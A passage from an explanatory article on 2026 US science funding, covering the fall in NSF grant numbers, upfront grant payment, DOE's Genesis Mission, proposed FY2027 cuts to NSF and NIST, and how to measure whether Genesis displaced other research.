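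Whitesides said the number of NSF grants had fallen 55 percent between 2024 and 2026, and their total value 30 percent. Kratsios promised to look into the figures. He said he wanted to get the money to scientists, and that the agency was making sure its awards matched the president's priorities. Republicans on the committee were friendlier. The chairman, Brian Babin, argued that NSF's use of academic reviewers favours liberal views, and asked how new grant rules would restore accountability.

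### Why the number of grants exaggerates the loss

NSF expected to make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal year 2026, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s. Part of the drop comes from a change in how NSF pays for grants. It used to pay for many in yearly instalments, but in 2026 it began paying for most new grants in full at the start and paid off older ones early.

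Suppose NSF has $6 million a year for chemistry grants worth $600,000 over three years. Under the old system, it pays $200,000 a year on each of 30 grants and starts ten new ones every year. Then it begins to pay for new grants in full:

- In the first year it still owes $4 million on 20 older grants. The remaining $2 million pays for only three new ones.
- In the second year it owes $2 million and can start six.
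- In the third year it owes nothing on older grants and can start ten again.

NSF would spend $6 million every year, but the number of new grants would fall by 70 percent before recovering. Paying off the older grants early would make the first drop steeper and the recovery faster. Young chemists looking for a first grant during the drop would still suffer, even though total funding for chemistry had not fallen.

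The total value of awards is therefore a better measure than their number. By 5 July NSF had made 2,179 grants, 42 percent fewer than at the same point in 2025, but had committed $2.2 billion, only 19 percent less, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. Republicans on the House committee had said in June that the total was "very commensurate" with earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with a shortfall of half a billion dollars.

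Nine days before the fiscal year ended, Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on grants. The withheld money can explain this shortfall, but paying grants in full can't, because it makes an agency spend money sooner.

### The dispute at the Energy Department

DOE has faced a similar accusation. In a November interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The way DOE ran its competition gives his denial some support, since the offices responsible for each field seem to have paid for projects in that field.

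DOE's biology and environment programme, for example, listed 58 selected Phase I projects. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, they would cost $29 million to $43.5 million in total. Many study water and clouds, which the programme already funded before Genesis. Gil could fairly say that this money stayed in environmental science, though it arguably left less for scientists who study clouds without AI.

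The competition's total of $293.76 million equals about 3.6 percent of the $8.24 billion that Congress gave DOE's science programmes for 2024, and part of the total came from elsewhere in the department. A loss of that size would be small for DOE but could be serious for a programme that paid an unusually large share.

Genesis is probably too small to explain much of the trouble at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH counted $1.2 billion toward the mission over two years, little more than 1 percent of its budget of nearly $50 billion a year. That budget has hardly changed in total, but *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) reports that the steady total hides deeper disruption for researchers. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) found that NIH was lagging in new grants by April, three months before it adopted its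 Genesis challenges.

### The larger cuts proposed for 2027

On the day of the July hearing, Kratsios said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The president's budget request shows how much the administration wanted to cut at NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

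| Budget | Requested change for FY2027 |
|---|---|
| NSF, total | Down 54 percent, to $4 billion |
| NSF, AI research | Down 32 percent |
| NSF, quantum research | Down 37 percent |
| NIST, total | Down 54 percent, to $854 million |
| NIST, AI work | Up 30 percent, to $73 million |
| NIST, quantum work | Down 31 percent, to $62 million |
| NIST, biotechnology | Down 33 percent, to $38 million |

The NSF figures come from *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026), and the NIST figures come from the House committee's document. About two-thirds of the NIST cut comes from removing one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, so the cut is less severe than the total suggests.

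The administration asked to cut funding for AI research at NSF by a third, so it probably wasn't simply trying to move money from other sciences to AI. The proposed cut to NSF as a whole is $4.8 billion, at least four times what the administration requested for Genesis at DOE, and most of that money would leave research altogether.

These cuts were only proposals. The president had asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, and Congress gave it more than twice as much. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the appropriations committees kept defending NSF while its standing in the executive branch collapsed. The committees' support offers scientists limited reassurance, because in 2026 NSF received its appropriation and then withheld a large part of it.

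### The case for large shared missions

Kratsios explained the administration's reasons in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report of more than 120 pages that he published the evening before the hearing. He presented it as a successor to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which led to the system of federal grants for university research. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026) describes Genesis as the most visible way agencies are carrying out the new report's ideas.

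Kratsios thinks the old system has become too passive. The White House's *Science* (2026) blames weakened meritocracy, misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability, and calls for "grand efforts" and new ways to fund research. Kratsios told the House committee that only the government can bring together the nation's resources for some large projects. Kuo (2026) writes in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* that Kratsios also wanted federal money to go to research that strengthens national security and the economy.

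This argument is strongest for things that many scientists can share. A chemist with $200,000 a year cannot build a robotic laboratory, and a hundred chemists with separate grants would probably not build one together. If NSF pays for the laboratory, all of them can use it. The same is true of large datasets and supercomputers.

NSF also defends larger and longer grants for individual teams. In August it invited researchers to request up to five years of support, so they could pursue difficult questions without needing quick results to win the next grant. NSF plans to test whether changing the length of awards and how it reviews proposals leads to better science. That is more than most funding agencies do, but NSF began changing its grants before it had the results.

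### The case for many smaller grants

Whitesides told Kratsios that fewer, larger awards mostly hurt young scientists and small laboratories. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that ordinary NSF grants mainly pay junior researchers, so cutting them reduces the number of people who can lead a field later. By early September, astronomy grants had fallen by half and materials research grants by more than 40 percent.

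NSF's social science directorate had made 84 new awards by August, about 11 percent of its usual number, mostly on subjects such as AI and decision-making. It had made none in sociology, archaeology, political science, economics or geography.

Uncertainty about how long the cuts will last adds to the damage. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, said universities can use their savings to support researchers through a bad year if they expect it to end. They are less willing to do this if the cuts might be permanent.

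Smaller grants also matter to Genesis because they fund the kind of measurements that AI models learn from, such as those in the protein archive used to train AlphaFold. Nobody could have predicted which of those experiments would be useful for AI in 2020.

The two sides agree on more than the hearing suggested. Lofgren supports large federal programmes in quantum research and fusion. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 R&D Priorities Memorandum* (2026) tells agencies to seek a larger share for foundational research and to favour the physical sciences, which include astronomy and materials. But NSF was cutting grants in those fields when the memorandum came out, and it planned to make over 30 percent fewer awards in 2027 in all its mathematical and physical sciences except physics.

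The sharper disagreement is over who decides how NSF spends its money. Congress debated the agency's budget, rejected the president's cuts and told it how evenly to divide the money. Lawmakers did not vote for Grand Research Challenges, however good its science turns out to be.

### How to find out whether Genesis displaced other research

Critics of the $5 billion often say both that it is old money under a new name and that it takes money from other science. Both claims can be true of different parts of the $5 billion, but not of the same dollar. If NIH would have awarded a cancer grant anyway, counting it toward the total takes nothing from other researchers. But if NSF cancels a chemistry grant to pay for a robotic laboratory, Genesis gains funding and chemistry may lose it.

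The way to tell them apart is to compare what Congress provided for each programme with what the agency awarded, before and after Genesis began:

1. Use the average for 2021 to 2024 as the starting point, because the administration had already disrupted grants in 2025.
2. Count dollars rather than grants, and include 2026 money that NSF spends as late as September 2027.
3. Find out where any missing money went.
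4. Subtract whatever the same field won back through Genesis.

Suppose Congress intended $100 million a year for a chemistry programme, which used to award all of it but awarded only $70 million in 2026. Suppose also that NSF's records show that $12 million of the other $30 million went to Genesis, $10 million went to Grand Research Challenges and $8 million had not yet been allocated. If chemists received $5 million of the Genesis money, the mission cost chemistry a net $7 million. Blaming Genesis for the whole $30 million would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

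Public figures give only an upper limit on how much of the $860 million lost by the NSF's six older directorates could be explained by Genesis. In July, the NSF announced $463 million in Genesis awards for laboratories and data infrastructure. If it paid all of that from its 2026 research account, Genesis could explain at most 54 percent of the loss. If it pays for the laboratories in four equal instalments, the limit falls to about 21 percent. The true share could be much lower, because the older directorates may have paid for some of the Genesis awards from their remaining budgets.

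NSF could replace these limits with an actual figure by publishing which programme paid for each Genesis award and what NSF did with the central account. DOE could likewise publish which offices paid for its 278 projects.
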